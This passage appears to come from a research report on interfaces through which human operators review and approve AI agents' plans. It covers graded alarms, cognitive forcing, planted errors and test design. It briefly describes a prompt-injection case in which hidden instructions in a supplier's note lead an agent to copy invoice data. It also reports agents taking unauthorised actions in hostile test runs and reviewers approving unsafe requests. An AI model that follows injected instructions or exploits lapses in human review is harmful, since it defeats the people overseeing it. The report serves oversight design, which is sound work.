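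A newer experiment found that graded alarms could make performance worse. In Zhou (2026), *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, 18 graduate students had nine seconds to check each X-ray image of a bag for weapons and other forbidden items. An automated aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Each student used both a two-state version of the aid ("Danger" or "Safe") and a graded one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe".

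The graded and two-state alarms didn't differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability. At 90%, people did worse with the graded alarm. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.87, below the 2.56 the aid achieved alone. With the two-state alarm, their sensitivity was about 11% above the aid's. Each reliability group had only six people, so the study needs repeating.

The results may conflict because only some participants could check the advice themselves. The students in the chemical plant couldn't look inside a container, so the grade was the best evidence they had. Zhou's participants could search the image themselves, and the hedged messages may have led them to overrule good advice. The confidence labels in the vehicle study, where people could also check the advice, brought no overall benefit either. Graded alarms are therefore most promising where operators are busy, false alarms are common and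 other evidence is scarce.

### Aviation's warnings, cautions and advisories

Aircraft designers grade alerts by urgency instead of likelihood. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out three levels in *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the text of a rule that took effect in 2011. The last column applies them to the coastguard station.

| Level | Crew must notice | Crew must act | Colour | Coastguard example |
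|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | The vehicle will launch into closed airspace in 20 seconds |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | Fuel will reach the return limit in ten minutes |
| Advisory | Yes, but less urgently | Possibly later | Any except red or green | A standby vehicle has a low battery |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example by using a light and a sound. Advisories are usually only visual. They can't be green because green normally means all is well. Designers must limit the use of red and amber elsewhere on the flight deck so that the colours keep their meaning.

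*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the FAA's guidance on the rule, explains how to handle several alerts at once. The most urgent comes first, and only one sound should play at a time. The system can hold back an alert that would distract the crew at a dangerous moment, and can combine alerts that have a common cause. If a faulty sensor keeps setting off an alarm, the crew can silence it, but not with a button they might press out of habit. The display must then show that the alarm has been silenced.

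Alerts for the most urgent dangers, such as flying towards the ground, have their own sound or voice message ("pull up"), because the crew would lose time finding the cause of a general alarm. A coastguard officer with 20 seconds to stop a launch needs the same kind of alert. If the officer's veto has a time limit, the alert level should also rise as the time runs out.

The FAA based its guidance on experience of certifying aircraft, not on an experiment that compared this scheme with others. Airline crews also train for a known set of alerts, most of which have a checklist. An AI agent can cause problems that nobody has written a checklist for, so the station's designers can copy the alert levels more easily than the prepared responses.

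### Marking a decision as high risk

A label can also show how much depends on a decision without suggesting that anything is wrong. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a vehicle-selection task. Financial incentives made some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but lost money each time they did.

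On high-risk decisions, people checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display didn't make decisions more accurate, but it reduced checking and removed the extra time people took over high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues consider this a benefit because it saved time without reducing accuracy. The benefit would be more doubtful for a system that seldom fails.

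The effect on wrong advice did not appear in a later experiment. In their 2025 study of adjustable detail, Tatasciore and colleagues marked missions "High" in red or "Low" in blue, and told the 73 participants that mistakes on high-risk missions would cost them more of their bonus. The label had no reliable effect on hit rate, correct rejection rate or decision time. They doubt that participants thought the stakes were trivial, because Loft and colleagues had used the same payment method.

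One possible explanation is the calculator, which gave people in the earlier experiment a separate way to check the advice. People in the later experiment could only study the screen more closely or open more of the Recommender's own reasoning. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Still, a designer who adds a high-risk label should put a specific check beside it, such as "Phone the lighthouse before launch", and allow enough time to do it.

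### Signals that justify doing nothing

Operators also need to know when to leave a system alone. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, had 24 people each monitor video from simulated fleets of three to nine automated vehicles and call for a remote driver if a vehicle got stuck. A green border around a video meant the vehicle was moving, amber that it had stood still for 10 seconds but would probably move again, and red that it might not be able to. A timer showed how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a text message gave the reason.

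When the researchers left out the amber alert in the last event of each trial, people called for a driver more often, whether or not the vehicle needed one. The researchers had expected people to miss more of the vehicles that needed help.

Amber apparently reassured people that the software had registered the stop. Without it, they could not tell whether the vehicle was waiting or had malfunctioned, and calling for help felt safer than doing nothing. More than half of the unnecessary calls came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average and gave people no sign of progress. In general, the longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene.

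The reassurance had a drawback, because people who saw the amber alert also called for help less often when a vehicle needed it. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a display that never had an amber alert, since these participants had learned to expect one. The alert was also missing only at the end of a trial.

The text messages had a stronger effect. People helped 92% of the time when the message was a request for help, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it wasn't. If a message wrongly reported a normal stop, people would probably leave a stuck vehicle without help.

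Bogg and Birrell suggest confirming when a vehicle is performing as expected and sending no message when it is unsure. But silence could also mean a broken connection or a problem the software has overlooked, so an explicit "unknown" is safer. The recorder that Hossain and colleagues built returned "unknown" for six of 120 violations and two of 120 harmless cases, so in that test the result was a reason to look more closely.

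Colours can also mislead. Amber in this experiment meant that people probably didn't have to act, while in a cockpit it means that the crew will have to. An officer who has worked with both could easily misread a coastguard screen. A signal reading "Stopped for passengers, no action needed" should be a different colour from one that requires a response.

### What fewer alarms cost

Every way of reducing alarms can cause an operator to miss something. The trade-off is easiest to measure when the designer raises the threshold. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* (2026) did this with recorded movement data, for an alarm that would tell hospital staff when a patient was getting out of bed:

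| Alarm threshold | False alarms per hour | Bed exits missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 5.9% |
| 35% | 2.9 | 7.1% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 10.1% |
| 70% | 0.7 | 13.0% |

Under the threshold rule, 20% is right if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 70% is right only if a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss, which is hard to defend for a patient who might fall. But the rule doesn't account for whether nurses respond. If they answered 80% of alarms at the lower threshold and at least 87% at the higher one, they would reach slightly more patients with the higher threshold, despite the extra misses. The study didn't involve nurses, so it can't show whether their response would improve that much.

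In a small experiment reported in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), 15 care providers used default alarm limits and 15 used limits adjusted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. But a limit widened for one patient may hide a change that the default would have caught. According to *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), earlier research found that nurses often keep the default settings, so designers can't count on staff to make these adjustments.

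The station could also run its monitor only on actions that might do lasting harm. If one in 20 of those were harmful, 48% of the monitor's warnings in the base-rate example would be correct, instead of 8%. But the monitor would miss every harmful action that the designer had wrongly classed as safe.

Waiting longer before warning can also reduce false warnings, because some threats disappear by themselves. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026) notes that very early alerts are more likely to be false and that false alerts can reduce compliance with later ones. However, waiting leaves the operator less time to respond, so a correct warning may come too late to be useful.

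Grouping replaces many alerts with one. If the weather feed fails, "No wind data since 14:10: 12 plans affected" is better than 12 separate warnings. But one of those plans may also have a fuel problem, which the officer could miss if the group hides it. The software should group only alerts with the same cause and show the fuel warning separately.

Severity levels preserve the response to the most serious alerts but worsen the response to the rest. People using the three-stage alarm in the chemical plant ignored 40 of the 52 yellow warnings, which left about 12 bad containers unrepaired. In the Swedish emergency departments, staff took nearly 15 minutes or longer to confirm a quarter of the less severe alarms. A designer should put an event at the lower level only if it can wait that long.

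An alert that gives a reason and a next action saves the operator from working out both. FAA rules require alerts to help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do, and some cockpits open the right checklist automatically. On the coastguard screen, "Headwind 24 knots, limit 20: send the surface vehicle" is far more useful than a red triangle. But if the wind reading is wrong, the alert may recommend the slower vehicle unnecessarily. The officer can catch the error only if the alert also gives the age of the reading and a quick way to check it.

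## Keeping the operator thinking

Warnings and explanations help only if the operator is still weighing the plans. After approving forty sound plans in a row, a coastguard officer may press "accept" on the next before reading it. Most ways of interrupting that habit make approval slower or harder, which takes time the officer may not have.

### Making people wait, ask or answer first

Cognitive forcing means changing the procedure so that people have to think when they decide. Clinicians have used it for years, for example in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

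Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The designs made a clear difference when the AI was wrong:

| Choice of ingredient when the AI was wrong | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
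|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Same wrong answer as the AI | 64% | 48% | – |

People with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI. Across all questions, forcing brought no gain, with 57% of ingredients right against 56%. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% against 72%). In the vehicle experiments, by contrast, a fuller display helped people accept good advice but not catch bad advice. A station that worries mainly about bad plans therefore has more reason to try forcing than the overall accuracy figures suggest.

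The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show whether a 30-second wait works better than a click. The wait would use up the officer's whole 25 seconds. An officer with a queue of plans might clear another one while waiting, whereas the participants had nothing else to do.

People caught more of the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted less, so a station that relies on an operator survey could remove an effective safeguard. When the AI's advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The rise from 3% to 6% among the other participants was not statistically significant.

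Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

### Own answer first, with and without a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Siddharth Swaroop, Buçinca and two colleagues tested what happens when people are also in a hurry. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short explanation with each recommendation.

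One group saw the advice together with the puzzle. Another group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of the three arrangements. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown turned red at zero, but people could still answer.

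| | Average score | Time per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, no AI | 0.66 | 86 s | – |
| No timer, advice first | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% |
| Timer, no AI | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| Timer, advice first | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |

"Bad advice" here includes second-best medicines. Without a timer, it made no reliable difference whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer. With a timer, people who saw the advice first followed more of the bad advice than people who answered first, but were 14 seconds faster. The two groups' scores were not reliably different.

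People followed bad advice 15 percentage points less often, but the score rose by just 0.02. Only 40% of the advice was bad, so the difference affects about six puzzles in 100. If people had found the best medicine in all six, the score would have risen by 0.03 to 0.06. The actual rise was smaller, so some of them probably replaced the AI's mistake with their own or rejected good advice.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on what happens to the puzzles people don't reach. In 20 minutes, the average person with the timer could do about 29 puzzles if they saw the advice first, and 22 if they gave their own answer first. At the average scores, that is about 22 points compared with 17. But seeing the advice first would also lead them to follow about seven pieces of bad advice, compared with four. For the coastguard, showing the advice first makes sense if nobody searches when a plan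 goes unreviewed, while asking for the operator's own answer first makes sense if a bad plan could lose the vehicle.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After working with the timer, they kept much of their hurried behaviour once it was gone. An officer may likewise keep rushing after a busy hour, even when the queue is short.

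All the information was on the screen, and the puzzles were new to everyone. Swaroop and colleagues point out that such puzzles may make people think hard anyway, so forcing them to think may add less than it would in routine work.

Answering first is also difficult when the plan is long. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that approving an agent's steps already requires operators to track its goals, current state and previous actions, and that current interfaces don't support this. No officer can draft a 12-step plan to compare with the agent's. Before showing a letter, the interface could instead ask the officer for one decision that the plan must match, such as "May this letter contain names?"

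### People who usually follow the machine

Some participants followed bad advice much more often than others. Swaroop and colleagues split them into two equal groups by how often they did so. A participant's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half, with or without a timer. Personality questionnaires predicted group membership only weakly, so a manager would have to observe how people respond to advice.

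People who followed bad advice less often did better than both the AI alone and people without AI. The others didn't reliably beat the AI. This difference is partly a result of how the groups were defined, because following bad advice lowers the score. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers formed the groups using the first half of the session and scored them on the second.

The two groups also responded differently to whether they answered before or after seeing the advice. On hard puzzles with a timer, answering first raised the accuracy of people who tended to overrely from 55% to 70%. The others were about as accurate either way, and faster with advice first. An interface could therefore ask only officers who tend to overrely to answer first. These results come from an exploratory analysis, so a station would have to test the approach. It would also need to identify those officers,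 which takes a long time if the planner is seldom wrong, since an officer who reviews 500 plans with a 2% error rate sees only ten bad ones.

A simpler response would be to tell people when they trust the system too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested such feedback with people who accepted or rejected automated advice on missions with uncrewed vehicles. When someone's trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message didn't make them use the advice more accurately. A more transparent display improved accuracy, decision time and workload, but adding the message didn't increase the benefit.

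The message may have failed because it told people to be careful without telling them what to look for. The confidence labels in the vehicle study had the same weakness. A message such as "You accepted three plans today that left out the wind" would give an officer something specific to check, though the experiment didn't test such feedback.

### Requiring a reason

A form that asks why the officer approves a plan forces them to find a reason, but they can write "looks fine" about any plan. Typing even ten words also takes about 15 seconds at 40 words a minute. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a more pointed version in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They say Buçinca's experiment required people to consider why the advice might be wrong, but none of the three designs reported for that experiment did so.

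In one study, 214 participants reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Before making a final judgement, one group had to pick a step and identify an assumption behind it, from a list or in their own words. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

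The assumption group missed the fewest errors and the what-if group the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked. The paper's summary says that the assumption question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this is true only in comparison with the other questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement in the assumption group were less than half those in the group without a question (odds ratio 0.45), although the assumption group had the highest unadjusted accuracy of all. The researchers assigned people to groups in turn, yet only 45 finished in the assumption group, compared with 60 in the group without a question. If people who disliked the question dropped out, that could have affected the comparison.

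In separate interviews with 12 people, five went to the draft first and concentrated on it. The questions led such people to return to the plan and often to the source material. This is plausibly useful, but the experiment doesn't show that it improves decisions. People rated the combined questions the most helpful but didn't reliably catch more errors with them.

If a station requires reasons, it should probably do so only when the officer overrules a warning or approves something irreversible. The prompt should be a question with a checkable answer, such as "Which wind reading did you use?"

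### Letting the operator edit the plan

People have to understand a plan before they can change it, so editing ought to keep them involved. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that planned and carried out six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. Some people could edit the plan before the agent started, some could approve or correct each action as it ran, and others could do both or neither. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model, so its error rates don't describe current agents.

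The researchers asked whether people trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan that experts had given the top rating, or distrusted a plan with a lower rating. The average calibration score was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. Half of the original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every one would also have scored 0.50.

The groups that couldn't edit show this most clearly, because everyone in them judged the same plans. They trusted about 87% of the good plans and 87% of the flawed ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of zero. This slightly understates how well they judged, because one "flawed" plan, for paying a credit card debt, still led to the right result in about three quarters of runs. But the currency plan never worked without editing, and at least 80% of these people trusted it.

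Editing improved that plan and damaged others:

| | Without editing | With editing |
|---|---|---|
| Currency plan (flawed): quality out of 5 | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Currency plan: correct results | 0% | 10–13% |
| Alarm plan (good): quality out of 5 | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Alarm plan: correct results | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| All six tasks: quality out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 |
| All six tasks: correct results | 53–54% | 47–56% |

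The ranges cover both the groups that could correct the agent's actions as it ran and those that couldn't. Editing lowered the quality of all three good plans. This matters more as planners improve, because operators will mostly be editing plans that are already good.

Correcting the agent's actions helped on one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 5% of trips came out right without corrections, compared with more than 20% with them. On this task the person could check a specific choice against the request, which is easier than predicting from a plan what will go wrong.

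Involvement also raised mental demand and took time. He et al. paid people who did both kinds of checking for an extra ten minutes, or about 100 seconds per task. An officer with 25 seconds can't rewrite a plan, but could change one setting, such as the vehicle or the route. The software should then recalculate the outcome and show what changed before the officer approves it, because the alarm results suggest people don't always notice when they have made a plan worse.

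### Showing two plans

An operator who sees only one plan can easily stop at asking whether it looks reasonable. Showing two plans side by side prompts the operator to compare their trade-offs. It also makes a plan easier to reject, because the operator doesn't have to come up with a replacement, which many people in Shaw and Nave's experiment couldn't do in time.

The vehicle and IMPACT experiments always showed a second option, so we can't tell from them whether it helped. Showing one isn't enough to prevent overreliance, since the students in the vehicle study still accepted more than a quarter of the bad recommendations. The closest evidence is earlier work, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations reduced overreliance. These explain why an AI chose one option over a plausible alternative.

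Showing a second plan adds to the reading time unless the screen shows only the differences, such as "12 minutes slower, 20% more fuel left". A second plan also doesn't help if both plans come from the same incomplete data. If the data omits a headwind, neither plan will account for it, and the comparison may only reassure the officer.

An independent second planner would help more. Suppose two planners each choose the right vehicle on 75% of missions and err independently. They would disagree on 37.5 missions out of 100, including three quarters of those where the first planner was wrong. The officer could concentrate on the disagreements. In practice, two planners that share a weather feed or a language model will make some of the same mistakes, and those mistakes will not show up as disagreements.

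### Showing the limits instead of the answer

An ecological interface shows the limits that any workable solution must stay within. Engineers developed the idea for process control, so that operators could handle faults that designers had not foreseen. An operator who can see these limits can judge a plan without repeating the planner's calculation.

The aerial vehicle's range is a simple case. If it flies at speed v for a total time T, and a wind of speed w blows against it on the way out and behind it on the way back, the farthest point it can reach and still return from is:

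- Range = T × (v² − w²) ÷ 2v

With an hour of fuel and a speed of 60 knots, the vehicle can fly out 30 nautical miles and return in still air. A 30-knot wind along the route cuts that distance to 22.5. The tailwind in one direction doesn't make up for the headwind in the other, because the vehicle spends longer flying into the wind than with it. If the map shows this limit as a line and the proposed search area is 25 nautical miles away, the officer can see in a second or two that the plan won't work. The line also shows which other areas the vehicle could reach.

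The limit has to come from a different source than the plan, or an error such as a missing wind reading will make both wrong. Someone also has to work out the limits in advance, and operators need practice in reading them. The approach suits fuel, distance and time better than questions of judgement, though an office agent's screen could still show which recipients may receive names. None of the experiments described here compared such a display with a recommendation under a 25-second time limit, so its advantage for fast planners is untested.

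### Planting errors in routine work

Airport X-ray machines insert fake weapons into images of real bags and reveal afterwards that they were fake. A control room could similarly plant bad plans among the real ones. People have more reason to check plans if they know that some are bad. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, people with the fuller display rejected more of the bad plans when the system was wrong more often, but those errors were real rather than planted, so the result supports the idea only indirectly.

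The signal-detection model gives a rough estimate of how planted errors affect the operator's decisions on real plans. With a planner that is right 95% of the time, the operator in the earlier worked example catches about 30% of bad plans when accuracy is the only goal. If the station adds 27 planted errors to every 100 real plans, a quarter of all plans are bad, and an operator using the new best cut-off catches 66% of them. Among the 100 real plans, the operator catches about two more bad ones but rejects about five more good ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan is at least about three times as bad as rejecting a good one.

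Reviewing the planted plans also takes time. An officer who was busy 80% of the time would now have slightly more work than they could finish. A station could plant fewer errors and plant them during quiet hours, when attention is most likely to drift, but a lower rate gives officers less reason to stay alert.

Planted errors can also train people to look for the wrong thing. If they all involve missing wind data, officers will get good at checking the wind but may miss other errors. Officers who suspect a test may also mistake a real emergency for one. The software must prevent a planted plan from running and notify the officer that it was a test immediately after the decision, so that nobody spends time acting on it.

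### Friction on every decision or on a few

One objection to all of these methods is that an operator who is short of time can't afford friction, meaning any deliberate extra effort before approval. The average cost is easy to calculate:

- Average added delay = share of decisions with friction × extra seconds on each

A 30-second wait on every plan adds 30 seconds to the average review, but a wait on one plan in ten adds only three. In the timed puzzles, people took an extra 14 seconds when they always gave their own answer before seeing the advice. When the order varied at random, people took 66 seconds on puzzles where they answered first and 43 on puzzles where they saw the advice first. At that 23-second difference, having operators answer first on one plan in ten would add an average of 2.3 seconds per review.

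Adding these delays to the time-budget example, with its 30-second reviews and five-minute deadlines, gives these shares of decisions that come too late:

| | No friction | One plan in ten | Every plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average added delay | 0 s | 2.3 s | 14 s |
| Late at 60 plans an hour | under 1% | 1% | 16% |
| Late at 96 plans an hour | 14% | 28% | Backlog keeps growing |

The objection therefore holds for friction on every plan when the officer is busy. At 96 plans an hour, even friction on one plan in ten doubles the share of late decisions. But if the station also lets ten routine plans an hour go ahead within preset limits, the share falls back to about 13%, so removing easy decisions can free time for more thought about difficult ones.

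Selective friction saves time only if it reaches the right plans. Suppose five plans in 100 are bad, and answering first cuts the share of bad plans that the officer accepts by 15 percentage points, as it did in the timed puzzles:

| Friction on | Extra time per 100 plans | Extra time per additional bad plan stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan | 23 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Ten plans picked at random | 4 minutes | 51 minutes |
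| Ten plans that include half the bad ones | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |

The agent's own confidence is a poor way to pick those ten, since the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely tell their good work from their bad. Better candidates are plans that nobody can undo, that conflict with an independent weather feed, or on which two planners disagree.

Selective friction can also make people less careful when there is no friction. Without a timer, when people in the mixed group saw the advice first, they followed bad advice more often than people who always saw it first. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, in which people rely more on advice they don't always get. The effect didn't appear with a timer, perhaps because people were already relying heavily on the advice. A station that introduces selective friction should therefore check how well its officers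 judge the plans shown without it, especially in quiet hours.

When an officer has 25 seconds to make a single decision, there may not be time even for selective friction. The students in the vehicle study took about 14 seconds to choose a vehicle unaided, which would leave 11 seconds to compare their choice with the software's. An officer who needs 20 seconds would have only five. Neerincx and colleagues suggest preparing for such cases with "plays", coordinated routines that a team defines and rehearses beforehand, as in sport. The officer then only has to judge whether a familiar play fits the situation, but the difficulty becomes recognising when none does. The proposal is based on a literature review and expert workshops.

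## Testing whether the interface works

A coastguard station can use a screen for years without finding out whether it helps officers stop bad plans, because most plans are good and nobody records which bad ones got through. To find out, an assessor has to give officers plans whose faults the assessor already knows.

### The test, step by step

1. Write down the decision and the time budget, such as "accept this search plan or send the other vehicle, within 25 seconds". Count a late answer as an error. Decide beforehand how large an improvement would justify the new screen, and how many good plans the station can afford to lose.
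2. Collect realistic plans and plant known errors in some of them.
3. Use the officers who will work with the screen, and train them on it. Send plans at the rate of a normal shift and then of a busy one, while the officers also handle their usual phone calls.
4. Compare the new screen with a plain one that contains the same facts.
5. For each screen, record the hit rate, the correct rejection rate, the decision time, the workload and how confident officers were in the decisions they got wrong.

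The planted errors should be ones that would do harm and that the station's other safeguards miss, such as a headwind the plan doesn't account for or a sound plan for the wrong area. They should also vary in how hard they are to spot. Volunteers who saw the consequence statement tested by Hossain and colleagues approved 7 of 40 unsafe requests whose fault lay in the action itself, such as a forbidden recipient, and 22 of 80 that were unsafe only because of earlier steps. A test with only obvious faults would therefore make an interface look better than it is.

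Tests should include some errors that originate outside the summary. In one example, a supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead an agent to copy raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to an approved auditor, and nothing in the request looks wrong. Other errors should be in the summary itself, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong summaries.

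Each bad plan needs a similar good one, or officers may learn to assume that every plan for area C is bad. Hossain and colleagues wrote 36 matched pairs of harmful and harmless cases to test the recorder behind their interface, and kept 24 of the pairs out of development. An interface test also needs cases that the designers haven't seen, because designers who know the cases can fit the screen to them.

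The assessor should also test how well the software works without officers. When the recorder blocked anything it classified as unsafe or couldn't classify, two agents carried out 6 and 7 unauthorised actions in 120 hostile runs each, compared with 52 and 58 without it. Blocking also stopped each agent from completing four of the 120 legitimate tasks. If blocking works this well on the station's own cases, officers' time is better spent on the cases the software can't classify.

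A result applies only to the system the station tested. Zhu and Cai argue that performance is a property of the whole configuration: the model, the software around it, the environment and whoever delegates the task. If the supplier replaces the model, the errors that reach officers may change even if the screen looks the same, so the station should repeat at least part of the test.

### Giving both displays the same facts

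Suppose the new screen shows the age of the wind reading and the old one doesn't. If officers catch more bad plans with the new screen, its design may have helped, or adding a line with the reading's age to the old screen might have worked just as well.

In the approval study, the rate of unsafe approvals was 30.8 percentage points lower with the consequence statement than with the plain prompt. It was only 8.3 points lower than with the log, which listed the same facts in time order, so only 8.3 points of the improvement came from how the facts were arranged. Without the log, the researchers would have attributed all 30.8 points to the arrangement.

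The plain display used for comparison also has to be well designed, because almost any new interface would beat a cluttered one. A station with enough officers could test three screens: the current one, the current one with the missing facts added, and the new one.

### What trust, satisfaction and speed leave out

A better interface may lower trust ratings, because people should trust an unreliable planner less once they can see its mistakes. Satisfaction ratings can also mislead. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people caught more of the AI's errors with the designs they liked less. Speed can mislead as well, because people can finish a review quickly by accepting the plan unread. In the third trace study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found errors sooner with the new interface but caught no more of them.

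The test should still measure time and workload, because they show whether officers could keep up for a whole shift. Ratings can show whether officers dislike the screen enough to work around it. None of these measures shows whether officers would approve a bad plan.

Researchers often assess people's confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% sure and wrong scores 0.64, and someone who always answers "50%" averages 0.25. In the approval study, the score fell from 0.210 with the plain prompt to 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the statement. But the score also falls when people make fewer mistakes and are just as sure of the ones they still make. The station should therefore report confidence in wrong decisions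 separately, because officers who are very sure of a bad plan they accept won't ask a colleague to check it.

### How many wrong plans a test needs

Only wrong plans count towards the correct rejection rate, so they determine how large the test has to be. Suppose officers reject 72% of wrong plans with the plain screen, as students did in the vehicle study, and the station wants to detect a rise to 82%. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the improvement is real. The number of wrong plans needed for each screen is:

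- n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With 0.72 and 0.82, the formula gives (1.167 + 0.496)² ÷ 0.01, or 277 after rounding up. The total number of decisions then depends on how common wrong plans are:

| Share of plans that are wrong | Decisions per screen | Review time at 30 seconds each |
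|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 554 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 4 | 1,108 | 9 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 5,540 | 46 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 27,700 | 231 hours |

Detecting a rise of five points instead of ten would take about 1,190 wrong plans per screen, more than four times as many.

The calculation assumes that decisions are independent, but careful officers catch more errors than careless ones, so each officer's decisions are correlated. If different officers use each screen, the assessor has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of wrong plans each officer judges and r is the correlation between one officer's decisions. With 25 wrong plans per officer and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the test needs 942 wrong plans and 38 officers per screen.

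Few stations have 76 officers to spare. If the same officers use both screens, each officer's general carefulness affects both results equally, so the test can be much smaller. Twelve officers could each judge 96 plans per screen, including 24 wrong ones, in about 50 minutes. Half the officers should start with the new screen, and the two sets of plans should be different but equally hard. With only twelve people, the result may not hold for other officers.

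The test also has to check that officers don't reject too many good plans. In the approval study, people accepted 105 of 120 legitimate requests with the log and 103 with the statement. The 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from a fall of 10.9 points to a rise of 7.5, so Hossain and colleagues don't claim that the loss is below five points. Ruling out a five-point loss takes about 710 good plans per screen if the true acceptance rate is 87% on both. A test of 1,108 decisions with a quarter of the plans wrong includes 831 good ones.

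### What existing studies can show

The same formula gives a rough idea of the smallest improvement that earlier experiments could reliably have detected:

| Experiment | Wrong cases per display | Smallest rise detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle study (2024), students without confidence labels | 1,600 | 4 points |
| Yan's permission rules | about 240 | 12 points |
| Approval study by Hossain and colleagues | 120 | 16 points |
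| Third trace study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 24 | 36 points |

These figures treat every decision as independent, so the real limits will differ somewhat. Still, a ten-point improvement would almost certainly have shown up in the vehicle study, so the small difference it found in the correct rejection rate (0.72 against 0.73) is good evidence that the fuller display didn't produce an improvement that large on that task.

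The trace study is much weaker evidence that its two interfaces are equally good. It could have reliably detected an improvement only if people had gone from catching 54% of wrong answers to catching about 90%. The approval study had only about a 30% chance of detecting a real 8.3-point difference, and would have needed about 460 unsafe requests per display to detect it reliably. Its result wasn't significant, but that doesn't justify rejecting the consequence statement, or adopting it as proven.

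### Limits of the laboratory evidence

Even a large experiment can differ from real working conditions, mainly because errors are usually far more common in the laboratory. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

Their volunteers came from social media, had two practice trials and worked for about 20 minutes without pay. Fatigue and boredom may be why Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and short sessions leave out both. Inexperience and low stakes could bias the results in either direction. A duty officer knows the coast better than a student does and has more to lose, but may also have learned to trust the planner.

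Data from people at work avoid some of these problems but usually don't show which decisions were correct, as with the Swedish hospital alarms and the 97% of prompts that Claude Code users accepted. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers did show this. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decisions were independent and the 13.6% rejection rate is accurate to about two percentage points. But the experiment didn't compare two displays of the same facts.

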